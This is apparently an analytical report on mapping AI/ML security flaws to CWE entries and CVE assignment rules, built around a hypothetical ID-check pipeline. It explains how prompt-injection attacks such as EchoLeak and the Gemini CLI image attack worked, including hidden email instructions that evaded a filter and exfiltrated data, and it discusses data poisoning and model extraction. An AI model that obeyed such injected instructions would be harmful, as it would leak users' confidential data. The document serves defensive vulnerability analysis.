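To make such choices easier, MITRE added a view called "Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products" in CWE 4.20, released in April 2026. A view is a selection of entries for a particular audience. This one contains 17 weaknesses, all of which were already in CWE, since the release added no new ones.

Thirteen of the 17 are general software weaknesses that often appear in AI products. MITRE's *General Software Weaknesses that Appear in Products that Use or Support AI/ML* includes several kinds of injection, unsafe file uploads, missing authorization, and loading stored objects from untrusted sources. The other four are in MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*:

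| Entry | What it covers | Level | Mapping status |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-1039 | Inputs made to mislead an automated recognition mechanism | Class | Allowed with review |
| CWE-1426 | Output of a generative model that the product doesn't validate | Base | Discouraged |
| CWE-1427 | Prompts that leave a language model unable to separate the developer's directives from outside text | Base | Allowed |
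| CWE-1434 | Settings that make a generative model err unacceptably often | Base | Allowed |

MITRE lists CWE-1426, CWE-1427 and CWE-1434 both as AI-specific and as general weaknesses. CWE-1039 is the only one it lists solely as AI-specific.

**CWE-1426** applies only to generative models, although its description, a product that acts on a model's output without checking it, seems to fit many composed vulnerabilities. It doesn't cover the ID-check company's approval code, which acts on a classifier's score without checking that the score belongs to the stored photo. None of the other 16 entries in the view covers unchecked output from a classifier either.

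Members of CWE's AI Working Group wrote CWE-1426, the entry for improper validation of generative AI output, in June and July 2024, and decided to publish it quickly and improve it later. MITRE's *CWE-1426* discourages using the entry because MITRE may still change it substantially and because analysts often misinterpret it. It instead recommends CWE-77 (command injection) for most prompt injection, CWE-94 (code injection) when a program executes the model's output as code, and CWE-116 when the product should have encoded the output before passing it on. GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output* shows that the entry was still marked "discouraged" in version 4.20.

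**CWE-1427** has been used more than CWE-1039, although it appeared only in November 2024. GCVE lists 19 vulnerabilities that refer to it, the newest from October 2026. Its classification as a child of CWE-77 treats the prompt as a command and the model as the component that executes it. MITRE calls the consequences "entirely contextual". The same weakness might make a chatbot use racial slurs, or let an attacker run code if the output goes to an interpreter.

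CWE-1427 has a narrower scope than its popular name, "prompt injection", suggests. According to GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, that term describes an attack, which may succeed because of this weakness or another one. The analyst should check that the mistake lies in how the product builds its prompts. If the product trusted third-party text it shouldn't have, or if a user got the model to break its rules, the root cause may be something else. This puts CWE-1427 in some tension with CWE-1039, which lists jailbreaking as an example.

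**CWE-1434** comes closest to a composed vulnerability. In MITRE's example, a company sets a coding assistant's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 2. The model then recommends nonexistent software packages more often. An attacker predicts one of the invented names and publishes a malicious package under it, and the next user who runs the assistant's code installs the package.

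The temperature setting is within the permitted range, and a model that samples randomly is supposed to produce unexpected output. MITRE says nobody can determine the best temperature in advance, so the company has to test. As of CWE version 4.18, CVE records contained no clear examples of this weakness. MITRE suspects that people report the eventual harm, such as code execution, without tracing it back to the setting.

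The Trail of Bits attack on Gemini CLI shows how hard these entries are to apply. Shrinking an image revealed an instruction, and Zapier then sent calendar data to the attacker. Use of CWE-1426 is discouraged, even though the tool did act on unchecked output. CWE-1427 is doubtful because the instruction came from a third party's image. CWE-250, "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", is more practical because the default configuration automatically approved every tool call. The AI/ML view lists "Excessive Agency" as another name for this weakness. CWE-250 directs developers to a repair they can make, but it doesn't cover the image or the resizer.

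### Attacks are easier to list than weaknesses

In a note in the view, MITRE admits that analysts still struggle to separate the common attacks on AI products from the weaknesses that make them possible. Recent research has concentrated on attacks and on how AI systems work, while efforts to identify weaknesses are at an early stage. According to the page for CWE-1426, this is normal for a new technology, since people first find out what they can break and ask about root causes later.

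The best-known catalogues for AI security mostly describe attacks. One of them is ATLAS, which MITRE runs separately from CWE. Its techniques are named for what an attacker does, such as "Poison Training Data" and "Publish Poisoned Models". mr-akuma's *LLM Threat Coverage Atlas* matches these two techniques to categories from other lists. NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, AI 100-2e2025, classifies attacks by the kind of system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

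OWASP, a non-profit community for software security, publishes a list of the ten main risks for applications that use language models. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) released the latest edition in September, drawing on thousands of real incidents. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists categories of different kinds. Prompt injection, the first, is an attack. Excessive agency, the third, is a design mistake. Misinformation is a harm, and improper output handling, which SC Media lists last, is close to a weakness in CWE's sense. Although the 2026 edition includes references to CWE, this mixture is less suited to root-cause mapping than to helping a team know what to worry about.

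In NIST's terms, the impostor's photo and a photo whose small changes make the classifier misjudge the forged card itself are both evasion. Grouping them is useful to a tester planning what to try on the pipeline, but an engineer repairing it needs to separate them, because replacing the resizer stops the impostor's hidden picture without fixing the classifier's own errors.

One weakness can allow attacks that a catalogue lists separately. If a resizer lets a customer submit a picture that looks different to the program than to a person, the picture the program receives could be a genuine card in one product and a written prompt injection in another. Both products need the same repair, but a reader couldn't tell that from a catalogue of attacks.

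### Chains and composites

CWE classes a vulnerability that needs more than one weakness as either a chain, in which an attacker reaches the weaknesses one after another, or a composite, in which they must all be present at the same time.

The classic chain is CWE-680, "Integer Overflow to Buffer Overflow". A program calculates how much memory it needs, but the result is too large for the type that holds it and wraps around to a small number. The program then reserves too little memory and writes past the end of it. Pillow's incomplete repair had a closely related fault, and correcting the sum that wrapped around would have broken the chain.

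A classic composite is CWE-61, which concerns symbolic links, files that redirect a program to another file. Suppose a program with high privileges writes to a temporary file with a predictable name, in a directory where other users may create files, and doesn't check that the name refers to the file it expects. An attacker can first create a link with that name that points to the system's password file, and the program then overwrites the passwords. Either an unpredictable name or a private directory would prevent the attack.

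Few combinations of weaknesses have their own CWE entry. MITRE's *Differences between Version 2.4 and Version 2.5* records three chains and five composites among the 940 entries of that older edition. None of the 17 weaknesses in the AI/ML view is a combination.

MITRE calls some individual vulnerabilities in AI products "chains". CVE-2024-5565 affected a library that turns questions into database queries and charts the results. Prompt injection (CWE-1427) let an attacker replace the charting code with arbitrary Python code (CWE-94). In CVE-2023-32786, prompt injection made a service fetch data from an address the attacker chose (CWE-918). In CVE-2024-3402, a chat program checked what users typed but not what the model replied (CWE-1426), so a reply could contain a script that ran in the user's browser (CWE-79). These descriptions show the order of events, but MITRE hasn't turned any of them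 into an entry in the AI/ML view that others could cite.

CWE can also record that one type of weakness may come before another. MITRE uses this relation to connect CWE-1434 to CWE-684, "Incorrect Provision of Specified Functionality". This connection covers only one step in a possible chain and leaves out the public package registry that made the coding-assistant attack work.

A CVE record can also list several weakness types. CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident-response centre, reproduces a November 2026 record about Kiro Web, an AI coding service from Amazon. The service mishandled markup, so an attacker could run commands in a subscriber's environment if the agent was running one of certain models, such as DeepSeek v3.2 or GLM-5, and repeated crafted content back to the user. Amazon listed both CWE-78 (operating-system command injection) and CWE-1427.

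Kiro Web itself mishandled the markup, so this isn't strictly a composed vulnerability. But the danger depended partly on which model a subscriber chose. Neither weakness type includes that detail, so it appears only in the free-text description.

A composite consists of weaknesses that each have their own entry, which makes it hard to use for the ID-check pipeline. It otherwise seems to fit, because the impostor needs two conditions at once: the classifier and the auditors receive different pictures, and a high score alone gets her an account. The second condition, automatic approval on a high score, is the service the company meant to offer, and no programmer would call it a mistake. MITRE's definition of a weakness is broad enough to include it, since the approval could contribute to a vulnerability, but an entry that broad would also describe every program that acts on a model's answer.

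### What CWE 5.0 changed

CWE 5.0, released on 28 October 2026, added 16 weaknesses, bringing the total to 956. Anyone mapping a vulnerability should therefore search the new entries before settling on an old one. Most of the release notes cover MITRE's new data format. A parallel edition, 4.21, supports tools that still need the old format, but it includes some of the new information only as notes.

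The new entry CWE-1461, "Hardware Simulation/Synthesis Mismatch", is a precedent for composed vulnerabilities. It concerns chip designs that behave differently in simulation than they do after a tool has turned them into circuits, so engineers approve a different version from the one customers receive. Similarly, the ID-check auditors inspect a different version of a photo from the one the classifier scores. A working group of hardware specialists developed the entry, and it covers only hardware, but MITRE can evidently define a weakness as a mismatch between two versions of one thing.

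The new format also adds a relation called "Overlaps", for the uncommon case in which one mistake could belong to either of two weakness types. CWE-1039 and CWE-1427 would be natural candidates, since the text of each is relevant to manipulated chatbots. The relation wouldn't help with a composed vulnerability, because the impostor exploits two conditions that do harm only together.

The changes to life-cycle phases are more useful. Entries can now refer to phases specific to AI development, and CWE-1434 already lists "Fine-tuning (AI)" as a phase for one of its mitigations. MITRE can also assign several phases to one way of introducing a weakness, where the old format allowed only one. The resizing problem needs several, because it arose when the company chose a resizer, when it set the upload size, and when it decided to store only the large photo. Listing only one phase would suggest that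 one team was responsible.

### Two mappings for the ID-check pipeline

The investigator's notes describe two problems. In the first, an altered photo makes the classifier misjudge the forged card itself. CWE-1039 fits this problem well, despite its other faults. In the second, a hidden picture appears only after resizing, and an investigator could defend either of two weakness types.

**CWE-1039** is defensible if the resizer and the classifier count as one recognition mechanism. This is a reasonable view of the pipeline, since the customer submits one photo and the company gets one score. People searching for attacks on machine learning would then find the record, and readers of MITRE's AI/ML view would recognise the type.

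This mapping leaves out the resizer. Most of MITRE's suggested mitigations for CWE-1039 harden the model, but a hardened classifier would still give the picture of a genuine card a high score. The mapping also gives both problems in the notes the same CWE number, so a manager could easily assume that one repair covers both.

**CWE-436**, the entry for interpretation conflicts, is defensible because two parts of the system read one file differently and the approval code treats the two readings as the same. It also points to the right repair, ensuring that the classifier receives the same picture the auditors see. Its parent, CWE-435, is a Pillar named "Improper Interaction Between Multiple Correctly-Behaving Entities", which is almost a definition of a composed vulnerability. A Pillar is too abstract to be a good mapping, but its existence shows that CWE has long covered failures of this kind.

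This mapping omits the machine-learning aspect of the vulnerability. Neither CWE-435 nor CWE-436 is among the 17 weaknesses in the AI/ML view, so a team that used the view as its checklist would miss both. The type also doesn't indicate that the attacker is after a false score. A critic could add that CWE-436 covers two products that disagree, whereas the ID-check company's program and human auditor are parts of a single system.

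CWE-436 is the better choice for the resizing problem because root-cause mapping is based on the mistake, and the company's mistake was to let the classifier and the auditors see different pictures. The investigator can add CWE-1039 as a second type, as Amazon listed two types for Kiro Web. A list doesn't show how the two are connected, so the description should state that the conflict between the two versions of the picture leads to the false recognition, as MITRE does for its chains.

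The variant of the pipeline that averages two scores is harder to classify. Both models scored the forgery reasonably, the customer didn't alter the photo, and it was the same at every step, so neither CWE-1039 nor CWE-436 applies. The AI/ML view has no entry for a rule that combines reasonable scores badly. The investigator would probably have to fall back on CWE-693, "Protection Mechanism Failure", from which another developer would learn almost nothing about what to avoid.

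## Deciding whether the problem gets a CVE ID

The investigator could file the resizing problem under CWE-436 without naming a product, but a CVE ID always belongs to a product. Whether the ID-check problem gets a CVE ID therefore depends more on who supplies the pipeline and who else can obtain it than on how the attack works.

CNAs decide whether to assign a CVE ID under the CVE Program's operational rules. Version 4.2.0 took effect on 25 August 2026. The rules distinguish between what CNAs must, should and may do. Many of the rules that matter for pipelines are "should" rules, which leave a lot of room for judgement.

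### Whether there is a vulnerability

The rules define a vulnerability in two ways. The first is "an instance of one or more weaknesses in a Product" that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The second is CERT/CC's definition, which covers violations of implicit security policies as well as explicit ones.

A composed vulnerability easily fits CERT/CC's wording, since the impostor's approval violates the company's policy. The phrase "in a Product" is harder to satisfy. None of the four components is defective, so the CNA has to treat the assembled pipeline as the product. That is natural if one supplier sells the whole pipeline. If the company joined components from four suppliers itself, the only product that contains the weakness is the company's own.

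A problem that fits the definition may still fall under an exclusion. Under rule 4.1.4, CNAs should not treat a physical attack as a vulnerability unless the product has a security feature, a supported claim or a policy that defends against it. The rule's examples concern access to hardware, such as a device that deletes its data after several failed logins. It is unclear whether a sticker on a stop sign counts as a physical attack, because the attacker never touches the car. If it does, the problem would qualify as a vulnerability only if the car's maker had claimed that the car can handle altered signs. The exclusion does not apply to Windows Hello, because recognising the right face is its security feature. It does not apply to the ID check either, because the check exists to reject forged cards and the impostor only edits a file, which is not a physical attack.

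Rule 4.1.6 is a bigger obstacle. Under this rule, CNAs should not treat every way past an "inherently imperfect" security tool as a vulnerability. Such tools, including spam filters, stop many attacks but could never stop all of them. The rule allows exceptions, for example if the tool's technique is "fundamentally ineffective" or if a particular implementation of it has a vulnerability.

A classifier that passes 1 in 1,000 forged cards is an imperfect detector by its own specification. If a customer slightly alters a photo of a forgery and the classifier misjudges it, a CNA could reasonably cite rule 4.1.6 and refuse an ID. With the hidden picture, however, the classifier correctly scored the picture it received, and the same trick gets any forgery past it, whatever its error rate. The mistake is in how the pipeline delivers pictures to the classifier, which is close to the exception for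 a faulty implementation. A sceptical CNA could still treat the whole pipeline as one imperfect detector, because the rule doesn't define where a detector ends. CWE-1039 similarly doesn't define where a recognition mechanism ends.

Under rule 4.1.3, CNAs should also count a default setting as a vulnerability if it allows direct exploitation or causes surprising or poorly documented security behaviour. They may make an exception if the default is widely known and consistently documented. There is a good case for counting Gemini CLI's default of approving every tool call, which Trail of Bits exploited. But CNAs should not count well-documented changes that an authorised user makes. For example, if a business bought the ID check as a product and lowered the threshold from 0.9 to 0.6 against the manual's advice, that change should not count as a vulnerability, even though it would let forgeries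 through.

Some rules favour the person who reports a problem. If a supplier accepts that its product has a vulnerability, CNAs should agree. If a CNA can't decide after a reasonable effort, it should assign an ID so that people can discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue under a common name.

### One ID, several or none

A CNA that accepts a problem as a vulnerability must then decide how many CVE IDs to assign. The basic test, in rule 4.1.9, is whether a developer could fix each of two problems without fixing the other.

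Under rule 4.1.10, interdependent conditions should count as one vulnerability. The rule's example is a buffer overflow that happens only when an integer overflow happens. In the impostor's attack, the mismatched pictures and the automatic approval likewise break the policy only together, so one ID should cover both.

The weakness that lets an altered photo make the classifier misjudge the forged card needs a separate fix, so the two problems would need two IDs if both qualified. The combined attack by Gao and colleagues makes the problems harder to separate, because it uses the resizer to make the classifier easier to fool. A CNA that is unsure whether two issues can be fixed independently should assign a single ID.

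When the components have different suppliers and a library has a bug, the library gets the ID and every product that contains the code shares it. This is why Red Hat could list its rebuilt vLLM and PyTorch packages under Pillow's identifier. Under rule 4.1.11, updating the library doesn't create a new vulnerability in those products. If several products have the same flaw in code that their developers wrote separately, each product should get its own ID.

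Nearest-neighbour resizing isn't a bug in this sense, so the most important rule for the ID check is 4.2.14, which covers products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality or specification. The CNA must determine whether that functionality or specification can be used securely. If it can, each product known to use it insecurely gets its own ID. If not, a single ID covers all the affected products.

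| Situation | IDs | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Two conditions do harm only in combination | One | 4.1.10, 4.2.15 |
| A developer could fix each problem without the other | One per problem | 4.2.11 |
| Several products contain the same vulnerable code | One, shared | 4.2.13 |
| Several products have the same flaw in separate code | One per product | 4.2.13 |
| Products use a function insecurely, though a secure way exists | One per known vulnerable product | 4.2.14 |
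| There is no secure way to use the function | One for all products | 4.2.14 |
| An attacker gets past an inherently imperfect detector | Usually none | 4.1.6 |
| The product was never publicly available | Usually none | 4.2.10 |

A CNA should assign a single CVE ID if it can't tell whether vulnerabilities can be fixed independently. It should assign several if it can't tell whether products share code, or whether there is a secure way to use a function.

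The company could use the resizer securely by also storing the small picture and showing it to the auditors, who would then see what the classifier scored. The resizer therefore gets no CVE ID, and each product that uses it insecurely needs its own. If ten suppliers sold similar identity checks, someone would have to find the mistake in each one and obtain ten CVE IDs. Those records would not mention an eleventh supplier with the same design.

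The CNA with the most appropriate scope, usually the supplier, has the right to decide first. If a supplier that is a CNA learns of a vulnerability in an upstream component, it must let the component's supplier decide first if that supplier is also a CNA. With a composed vulnerability, this could leave the reporter going back and forth between suppliers. The ID-check supplier might blame the resizer, and the resizer's supplier might reply that its product works as documented.

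If a vulnerability is public and the responsible CNA refuses to assign an ID or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a Root (an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs) must decide whether the vulnerability exists. If it does, the Root must direct another CNA to assign the ID. If the vulnerability is unpublished, a reporter who is told that nothing is wrong must use the dispute procedure. At a forum in July 2026, Daniel Larson of CISA said that AI tools now find vulnerabilities in dependencies and abandoned projects where it is unclear who should assign the ID, according to notes from the CVE Program (2026).

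### The argument over VU#425163

Some flaws have no supplier. CERT/CC's note VU#425163 concerns gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts a model's numbers to reduce its errors. According to the note, attackers can make classifiers trained this way give arbitrary wrong answers. CERT/CC tracks the problem under its own number, without a CVE ID.

CERT/CC is a CNA, so Spring and colleagues asked whether it would have been justified in assigning a CVE ID. They worked through version 3.0 of the CNA rules, which was then in force.

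Spring and colleagues first had to show that the flaw was a vulnerability. Under the old rules, a CNA had to count a flaw as a vulnerability if the product's owner said it was one. But nobody owns gradient descent, and the basic method for neural networks dates from the late 1980s. A CNA was also supposed to count a flaw that violated a product's security policy. Spring and colleagues argued that an acceptable error rate could serve as such a policy, and that an attacker violates it by submitting inputs that would otherwise be rare. Finally, a CNA could count a flaw that had a negative impact, and some systems trained with gradient descent would surely suffer one.

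Spring and colleagues then decided how many IDs the flaw needed, under an earlier version of what is now rule 4.2.14. They compared gradient descent with floating-point arithmetic, the approximate way computers handle fractions. Floating-point rounding errors have led to vulnerabilities such as CVE-2006-6499, but programmers know how to handle these errors safely, so each faulty program gets its own ID. But nobody knew a secure way to train a model with gradient descent, so a single ID would cover every affected system, as it does for a broken cipher.

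The remaining conditions were easy to meet. The note was public, the algorithm was publicly available, and coordinating such reports was within CERT/CC's scope. The rules also required CNAs to consider nothing else. Spring and colleagues concluded that, by the letter of the rules, VU#425163 deserved an ID.

Several people at CERT/CC, including some who co-wrote the paper, nevertheless thought a weakness category would suit the problem better. They worried that the algorithm had no owner who could be held responsible for fixing it. They also pointed out that many models never receive input from an attacker, so training by gradient descent doesn't by itself make a system exploitable.

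Their most practical objection was that an ID would have created an obligation nobody could fully meet. Many organisations require staff to promptly fix every vulnerability that has a CVE ID, but the only remedy for VU#425163 was defence in depth, which means surrounding the model with other protections. Spring and colleagues left open whether the rules or the analysts' intuitions should change.

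Since then, some changes to the rules have weakened the case for an ID and others have strengthened it. Version 3.0 had no strict definition of a vulnerability, whereas the current version refers to weaknesses in a product and to harm. Rule 4.1.6 gives a CNA a new reason to refuse, at least when the classifier is a security tool. However, rule 4.2.3 forbids CNAs from basing the decision solely on the type of technology, and lists machine learning as an example. Rule 4.1.13 also allows CNAs to recognise new vulnerabilities when conditions outside a product change, and cites the ID for MD5, the broken fingerprinting method.

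Today the argument would be about whether a classifier that attackers can force into any answer is "inherently imperfect" or "fundamentally ineffective". The second description is defensible for a classifier that guards something valuable. Rule 4.1.6 doesn't obviously apply to a classifier that helps to steer a car, because its purpose isn't to detect attacks. The rules as written still favour an ID for VU#425163, though less clearly than they did in 2020.

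Spring and colleagues also considered giving IDs to individual trained models. Their example was a T-shirt with a printed pattern that hid its wearer from two popular person detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2. An ID for one model and one attack would allow more specific advice. An operator could make people wear uniforms, for instance, or switch to infrared cameras, which are harder to fool with a printed shirt.

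If trained models were given CVE IDs, every released model would have open IDs, because every trained model was vulnerable to attackers who knew its defences. The paper's estimate was that this would likely add no more than several hundred IDs a year to the roughly 20,000 that CNAs assigned in 2019. The larger worry was that researchers might see an ID as a black mark and stop sharing their models. Spring and colleagues found one possible precedent, CVE-2019-8760, which was assigned to Apple's Face ID even though Apple fixed it by "improving Face ID machine learning models".

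### Whether IDs belong on models or applications

NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and distributes models and frameworks, would not object to the Face ID record. Its *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* proposes two questions for anyone who wants to assign an ID to a model: whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether an ID would help users of this particular model find and fix something, rather than only restate an attack that works on all models. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is almost always no. For example, a classifier misled by an altered image is still applying its parameters as trained.

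NVIDIA compares such attacks to blind SQL injection. If a web form pastes a visitor's text straight into a query written in SQL, a database query language, an attacker can type pieces of SQL and extract secret data one bit at a time. The database runs the query as designed, and the application is at fault for passing it on. Similarly, if an application lets strangers query a model without limits or checks, NVIDIA would assign any CVE ID to the application.

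NVIDIA makes an exception for deliberately poisoned models. An attacker who tampers with the training data can make a model misbehave whenever a hidden trigger appears in its input. The resulting weights file differs from a sound one, so users could identify the file to avoid by its ID. NVIDIA still often prefers supply-chain measures, such as checking where data came from. The exception is compatible with CNA rule 4.1.8, under which CNAs may count products that somebody has modified to become malicious as vulnerabilities. The sabotaged modules in the experiment by Zhang, Ji and Wang would also be candidates for an ID.

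Published records often follow NVIDIA's approach. In CVE-2024-3303, which CIRCL reproduces, an attacker could use prompt injection to steal the contents of a private issue from GitLab EE, a product for managing software projects. The record lists GitLab versions from 16.0 onwards and the releases that fixed them. Its title and summary don't name a particular model. An administrator can act on this information without knowing about language models.

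The SQL analogy is harder to apply when no application author has broken a documented rule. Developers who paste visitors' text into a query ignore standard web security advice, and databases offer a safe alternative. The developer of the ID-check pipeline used a resizer as its manual described and a classifier whose specification covered ordinary photos. The documentation didn't include an instruction to store the small picture. If a framework resizes pictures automatically, a developer might not know about the step.

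This makes the developer less blameworthy, but the CNA rules require an exploitable weakness, not carelessness. NVIDIA's conclusion therefore holds for the resizing problem, even though the analogy is imperfect. The application is the only place where both versions of the photo are present, and its developer can fix the problem.

The analogy is weaker for photos that make the classifier itself go wrong. NVIDIA attributes this failure to applications that don't detect or limit adversarial queries. Developers know how to prevent SQL injection completely, but Spring and colleagues noted that researchers had quickly shown most advice on defending models to be inadequate. A company can limit how often each customer submits a photo, but it can't refuse photos from strangers if its business is to sign them up. An ID on the application would then have the same fault NVIDIA finds in an ID on the model.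 It would describe an attack that works on nearly every such product and offer no dependable fix.

NVIDIA also summarises the CVE Program's definition too narrowly. It mentions only guarantees of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and omits violations of an implicit security policy. This omission matters most for composed vulnerabilities, where the policy is often only an assumption about how the parts fit together.

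The CVE Program took most of 2025 to work out its advice. Its AI Working Group was drafting a position for CNAs by 8 January, according to the program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025). Two weeks later, the CVE Program (2025) reported "surprisingly mixed results" from the group's survey on assigning IDs in AI cases. The group was still trying to agree on the difference between terms such as "model" and "system".

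The working group published a blog post on 18 February and asked CNAs and other AI groups for feedback. Minutes of the CVE Program's board meeting the next day show that the corresponding CWE group had contributed to the post and that the two groups were working together on grey areas between weaknesses and vulnerabilities. By October, the working group had drafted a longer playbook for organisations that release AI products, covering problems such as prompt injection and the unsafe loading of model files. The group told the board that most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves. In the discussion that followed, the board still saw a need for precise guidance on how to distinguish vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits, a question that had also divided CERT/CC.

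One argument for assigning CVE IDs more widely is that they give a problem a common name. Zafran's post *No CVE, No Problem* argues that if each researcher describes a data-poisoning attack differently, defenders find it harder to write detection rules or set repair deadlines. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* adds that attacks on models can stay hidden for a long time, because most security tools expect deterministic behaviour. Both companies sell security products, but Spring and colleagues, who don't, expected a similar benefit and hoped that IDs would lead to conversations between the researchers who break models and the staff who run them.

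*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) describes CVE, CWE and the NVD as built for static flaws in code, and calls for a separate global database of AI vulnerabilities. Such a database could record flaws in a training method or a whole family of models. But security staff would have one more place to check, and their scanners and patching rules depend on CVE IDs.

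There is a good case for giving the flaw a common name, but that doesn't require a CVE ID for every model. An ID is most useful to people who run a product and need to know whether their version is vulnerable. If every classifier has the flaw, they already know that theirs does, and a weakness type such as CWE-1039 can provide the name.

### Two attack chains, each with one ID

CNAs have assigned IDs to attacks on machine-learning systems that needed several steps. An early case is CVE-2019-20634, which affected Proofpoint Email Protection, a filter for unwanted and malicious email. The filter wrote its scores into message headers. An attacker who collected enough of these scores could train a copy of Proofpoint's model, study the copy to learn what earned a favourable score, and write malicious emails accordingly.

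No step in this chain is remarkable by itself. Scores in a header are useful to administrators, a copied model harms nobody until someone uses it, and every spam filter misses some spam. The record lists the whole chain as one vulnerability in one product. Under today's rules, a CNA might object that the attacker had only got past an inherently imperfect detector. The reply would be that revealing the scores was a specific implementation mistake, which Proofpoint could correct without improving the model. NVIDIA similarly blames model copying in general on unrestricted queries or outputs that reveal too much.

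EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a longer chain in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents. An outsider sent an employee an email with hidden instructions for the assistant, worded so that Microsoft's prompt-injection filter missed them. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. The instructions made the model put confidential data into the address of an image. The employee's program loaded the image automatically through a Microsoft service that its security settings allowed, sending the data to the attacker.

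Microsoft assigned one ID for all of this and repaired the service on its own servers. Using one ID is consistent with rule 4.1.10 if the leak needed every link. One could also argue for several IDs, because Microsoft could have repaired the injection filter and the loading of images separately, and either repair might have been worth making alone. A single ID is simpler for customers, who had nothing to install, but other developers learn little from it about which links to look for in their own products. At the CVE Program's forum in July 2026, Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys asked more generally for records that better represent how vulnerabilities combine.

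Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 (critical) under CVSS 3.1, and the NVD scored it 7.5 (high). They agreed that an attacker needed only network access and that the harm to confidentiality was high. Microsoft also found that the attack affected resources beyond the vulnerable component and did some harm to integrity, while the NVD found neither effect. Part of the gap comes from disagreement about where the vulnerable component ends, which is hard to settle when the attack runs through an email, a model and an image loader.

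### How many records concern attacks on models

Proofpoint and EchoLeak belong to a small group of CVE records. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, examined about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025 and classified 1.57% (roughly 2,000) as relevant to AI. About two thirds of these were traditional vulnerabilities in the software that surrounds models, such as the flaws in Pillow and llama.cpp. The rest, about 670 or 0.52% of all records, involved adversarial attacks. Disclosures of this kind increased from 2024.

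There were too many records to read by hand, so Maugeri built a system of AI agents to sort them. One part proposed a category for each record and another criticised the proposal. The system then matched the adversarial records to NIST's taxonomy of attacks, and some of its categories had little coverage.

The figures are rough estimates. Adversarial records are so rare that even a low error rate would greatly affect the count. If the system wrongly labelled just 2 in 1,000 of the records unrelated to AI, it would add about 250 false cases to a total of about 670. Many CVE descriptions are also too short to show whether a model was involved. Maugeri recommends that future work use the full text of security advisories, related weakness entries and more advanced language models.

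A study of CVE records can count only problems that received an ID, so the low share can't be used to estimate how often machine-learning systems are vulnerable. It could mean that attacks on models are rare, that suppliers regard them as outside the system, or that most affected pipelines are private.

### The ID-check decision under three arrangements

Suppose first that the company built the ID check for its own use. Under rule 4.2.10, CNAs should not assign IDs to vulnerabilities in products that were never publicly available. The ID check is an internal tool that no one else can obtain or license. Anybody can use the upload form, and CNAs do assign IDs to vulnerabilities in online services, but this company offers its customers accounts, not ID checks. No other organisation runs the pipeline or has anything to patch. The resizer gets no ID either, because there is a secure way to use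 it. The hidden picture therefore gets no ID, even though it lets impostors open accounts, and the investigator has to report it by another route.

The outcome changes if a supplier sells the same pipeline as a package that businesses install. The package is a public product with version numbers, and its buyers need to know which versions store a different picture from the one the classifier scores. The hidden picture should get one ID, issued for the package. The altered photo that fools the classifier probably gets none, because of rule 4.1.6. It could get one if the supplier accepts the problem as a vulnerability, since CNAs should then agree.

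Who finds the problem might also matter. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets extra conditions for AI companies that want to assign IDs to vulnerabilities their models discover. If the supplier is a CNA, the company must leave the decision to the supplier. Otherwise, the company can assign an ID after 72 hours if no other CNA has done so. It must not assign one if the only exposed installations are unsupported or have no real security relevance. A company whose model flagged the resizer alone, without a product that used it to make a security decision, would struggle to meet that last condition.

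In the third arrangement, the company keeps the full-size photos but sends copies to another firm's online scoring service, which shrinks them before classifying them. Different organisations now hold the two versions of each photo, so the outcome depends on rule 4.2.14. If the service also accepts 256×256 photos, leaves them unchanged and documents this, customers can use it securely by shrinking each photo themselves and keeping the result. The mistake is then in each customer's private pipeline and gets no ID, as in the first outcome. If the service always shrinks photos and never reveals the small version, customers have no secure way to use it, and the service should get a single ID. The record must carry a tag showing that the product exists only as a hosted service.

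The scoring firm might still decline to assign an ID. OpenAI (2025), a CNA for its own products, generally assigns IDs for software it distributes and generally doesn't for problems on its servers. It also excludes jailbreaks and other unwanted model behaviour from its policy. A firm with a similar policy could replace the resizer overnight and do nothing more, but its customers would still have accounts that impostors had opened before the repair. Under rule 4.2.2, CNAs should publish a vulnerability and assign an ID if other parties need to act or reassess their risk. Here every customer would need to check its past approvals, which is a good reason to assign an ID even though nobody has a patch to install.

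## Testing for the problem, and why standard scanners report nothing

The investigator found the ID-check problem by drawing the data flow by hand and asking what each component assumed about its input. Most companies rely mainly on automatic scanners, which can check every new release within minutes. Standard scanners run on the ID-check pipeline would report flaws in individual components or nothing. Even if a packaged version of the pipeline got a CVE ID, a scanner could report the hidden picture only after somebody had found it another way.

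### How each kind of scanner reaches a finding

A scanner that uses **version matching** looks up each installed product by name in CVE records, then checks whether the installed version is in the affected range. Suppose the ID-check pipeline decodes photos with Pillow 12.1.0, which still has the PSD flaw (CVE-2026-25990). The scanner reports the flaw even if the upload form refuses PSD files, because it doesn't check how the company uses the library.

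If the company upgrades to 12.2.0 and no other record applies, the next scan reports nothing. The impostor's photo still works, but the scanner misses the problem because no record describes nearest-neighbour resizing as a flaw.

**Static code analysis** examines source code without running it. Many analysers use taint tracking, which marks data from outsiders as tainted and follows it through assignments and function calls. The analyser reports a finding if the data reaches a dangerous operation, such as a database query, without first passing through code that makes it safe. Taint tracking works well for SQL injection.

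In the ID-check pipeline, an analyser can trace the uploaded file through the decoder and resizer to the classifier. It can't tell from the code which photos will score highly, because the score depends on how the program combines the pixels with the classifier's large set of numbers. The analyser's rules therefore have to treat the score as either clean or tainted. If they treat it as clean, the trace ends there. Otherwise it continues to the approval code, which compares the score with 0.9, but such a comparison isn't on the usual lists of dangerous operations.

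Adding that comparison to the list wouldn't help much. The customer's photo is supposed to influence the decision, so the analyser would give the same warning about a pipeline with a safe resizer.

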